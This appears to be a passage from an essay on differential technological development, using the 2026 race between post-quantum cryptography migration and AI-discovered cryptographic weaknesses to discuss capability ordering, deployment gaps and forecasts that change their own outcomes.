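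Steering technology need not be futile even if, as *Differential technological development* notes, anything feasible may get developed eventually, because the proposal doesn't depend on preventing anything. A vaccine that arrives before a pandemic saves lives even if the pandemic was inevitable. Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, use the example of low-emission technology. The sooner solar panels become cheap, the less coal people burn, even if they don't stop burning it altogether.

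Protective and dangerous AI abilities often come from the same model. A system that is good at finding software flaws can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Labs can't easily train one ability without the other, so speeding up protective technology may require giving defenders a model months before anyone else gets it.

Forethought hopes that some useful applications, such as tools that help people coordinate or that automate safety research, can be sped up separately from progress towards superintelligence. It wants them to arrive early because it considers the silent path unusually dangerous. Investors could fund these tools, and governments could encourage their adoption. This is worth trying only if the silent path is fairly likely but not inevitable.

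Forethought thinks the order "might be pretty malleable", but it offers no example of anyone having deliberately changed it. Adoption is surely easier to influence than feasibility, because a government can require its agencies to install an existing safeguard but can't make someone think of a new one.

### The race to replace the internet's cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. A large enough quantum computer could solve several of them, though nobody has built one yet. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore published post-quantum cryptography standards based on different problems, chosen to resist such machines. If organisations switch to the new standards before someone breaks the old cryptography, the break will do much less damage.

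For years, planners assumed they were racing against quantum computers. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a June 2026 executive order, gives advances in quantum computing as the reason to hurry.

AI found weaknesses first. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. They also moved up the dates for migrating their own systems:

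| Who is migrating | Earlier target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies' most important systems | 2035 | End of 2030 for exchanging keys, end of 2031 for digital signatures |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems sooner |

The federal dates come from the June order (The Hacker News, 2026). National security systems follow separate rules, which require new purchases to use quantum-resistant cryptography from 1 January 2027. Google had already set a target of 2029 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move faster. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, supported the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

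Although the planners expected the wrong threat, they mostly chose the right safeguard. The new standards rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say these weaknesses don't affect the standards. If one safeguard works against two threats, people can sometimes prepare well without knowing which threat will arrive first.

But AI is also getting better at attacking the replacements. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped its researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. In November the company shared a new attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of NIST's main standards. Cryptographers assessed it in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer, and for the key sizes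 in the standards it takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It matters because it means larger keys would add less security against quantum computers than experts had believed.

The cryptographers expect someone to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not by enough to threaten the standards. They still recommend migrating, because far smaller quantum computers could break the old systems. They also recommend combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace any one scheme. These precautions suit people who don't know which scheme will fail first.

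The race has no clear result yet. Anthropic and OpenAI used AI to find weaknesses in existing cryptography before they had finished migrating themselves. If the milestone is a practical attack on systems in use, nobody has publicly shown that these weaknesses allow one. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how far away such an attack is.

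### Why the length of the gap matters

Migration to quantum-resistant encryption may need to finish years before anyone can break the old encryption. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warns adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could decrypt once they have a way to do it. Suppose an agency finishes migrating at the end of 2030, attackers break the old encryption at the end of 2035, and the agency's messages need to stay secret for ten years. Although the agency migrated five years before the break, the attackers can still read any message they collected from 2026 through 2030 while it is sensitive. To prevent this, the agency would have had to finish migrating by the end of 2025.

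Digital signatures mostly don't have this problem, since a forged signature is of little use once everyone has stopped accepting the old kind. That may be why the June order allows an extra year for them.

The gap also matters because safeguards take time to deploy. Suppose a safeguard becomes possible in year 10 and takes two years to deploy, and the threat arrives in year 20. The safeguard is in place eight years early. If AI progress runs five times faster but deployment still takes two years, the safeguard becomes possible in year 2 and the threat arrives in year 4. The gap has shrunk from ten years to two, and deployment takes all of that time. If progress were any faster, the safeguard would be late, even though the predicted order would still be correct.

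In the shared-speed model, the overall speed of progress changes the gap between two capabilities but not their order. Suppose the median waits are 10 years for the safeguard and 14 for the threat, and the only uncertainty is the shared speed, with the same spread of 0.7 as before. The safeguard is then certain to become possible first. But there is about a 16% chance that progress is more than twice as fast as expected, which would make the gap too short for a two-year deployment. Someone planning the deployment therefore needs to forecast dates, or at least the speed of progress.

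Deployment times can shrink too. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their migrations from several years to months once they had a strong reason to hurry. But two rich software companies can replace their systems much faster than a hospital or a water utility. The NSA's advice includes deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update, and a security executive whom Otto quotes expects the most difficulty in critical infrastructure and at organisations short of money and staff. AI might help rewrite software faster, but somebody still has to replace the old equipment.

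Slowing AI development as a whole would lengthen the gaps between capabilities without changing their order. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates three aims that people often combine when they ask for slower progress: getting protective technologies first, having fewer sudden jumps, and delaying the dangerous technology. Someone who is happy with the expected order could still support slowing down after each breakthrough to give safeguards time to spread. That requires people to notice the breakthrough, so the essay also suggests making development more transparent.

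### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Publishing a forecast of the order can change the order. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories hoped people would use a "defenders' window" to make computer systems much more secure, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). If hospitals and water companies take the advice and the attacks fail, the warning will have worked, but it may look like a false alarm.

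Forecasts that change people's behavior are hard to score. Suppose attackers have an 80% chance of beating defenders if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by 0.6 points because defenders work harder. A forecaster who publishes 80% lowers the real chance to 32% and will look badly overconfident. The only published forecast that matches the real chance is 50%, since 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. A forecaster who cared more about helping defenders than about accuracy would publish 100%, which lowers the chance to 20%.

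A forecast can also help make itself true. If the leading labs believe that AI research will be automated first, and that whoever automates it will pull ahead, they have a reason to train their models for it, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. If investors instead expected ordinary office work to be automated first, they might put more money into that. Either order could come about because enough people expected it, so the outcome would not show that the forecasters understood which task was harder.

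One way to deal with this is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance that attackers win the cryptography race if the federal deadline stays at 2030, and the chance if it moves to 2028. A forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met. The comparison is also skewed, because a government is more likely to bring its deadline forward when it has learned something alarming. Another way is to record forecasts privately and publish them after the event. Nobody can react to these forecasts beforehand, so they can be scored fairly, but they are useless for planning.

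People who act on a forecast can change the order it predicted, but this is hardly a problem for most of the milestones researchers have scored so far. Probably no lab changed its robotics budget because a 2016 survey put laundry before LEGO. The problem is much more serious when people care enough about the order to act on it. In the cryptography race, warnings have brought migration dates forward, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have delayed the first practical attack by withholding their methods. A forecaster who said at the start of 2026 that the attack would come before migration could have been right about where things were heading and still score badly.
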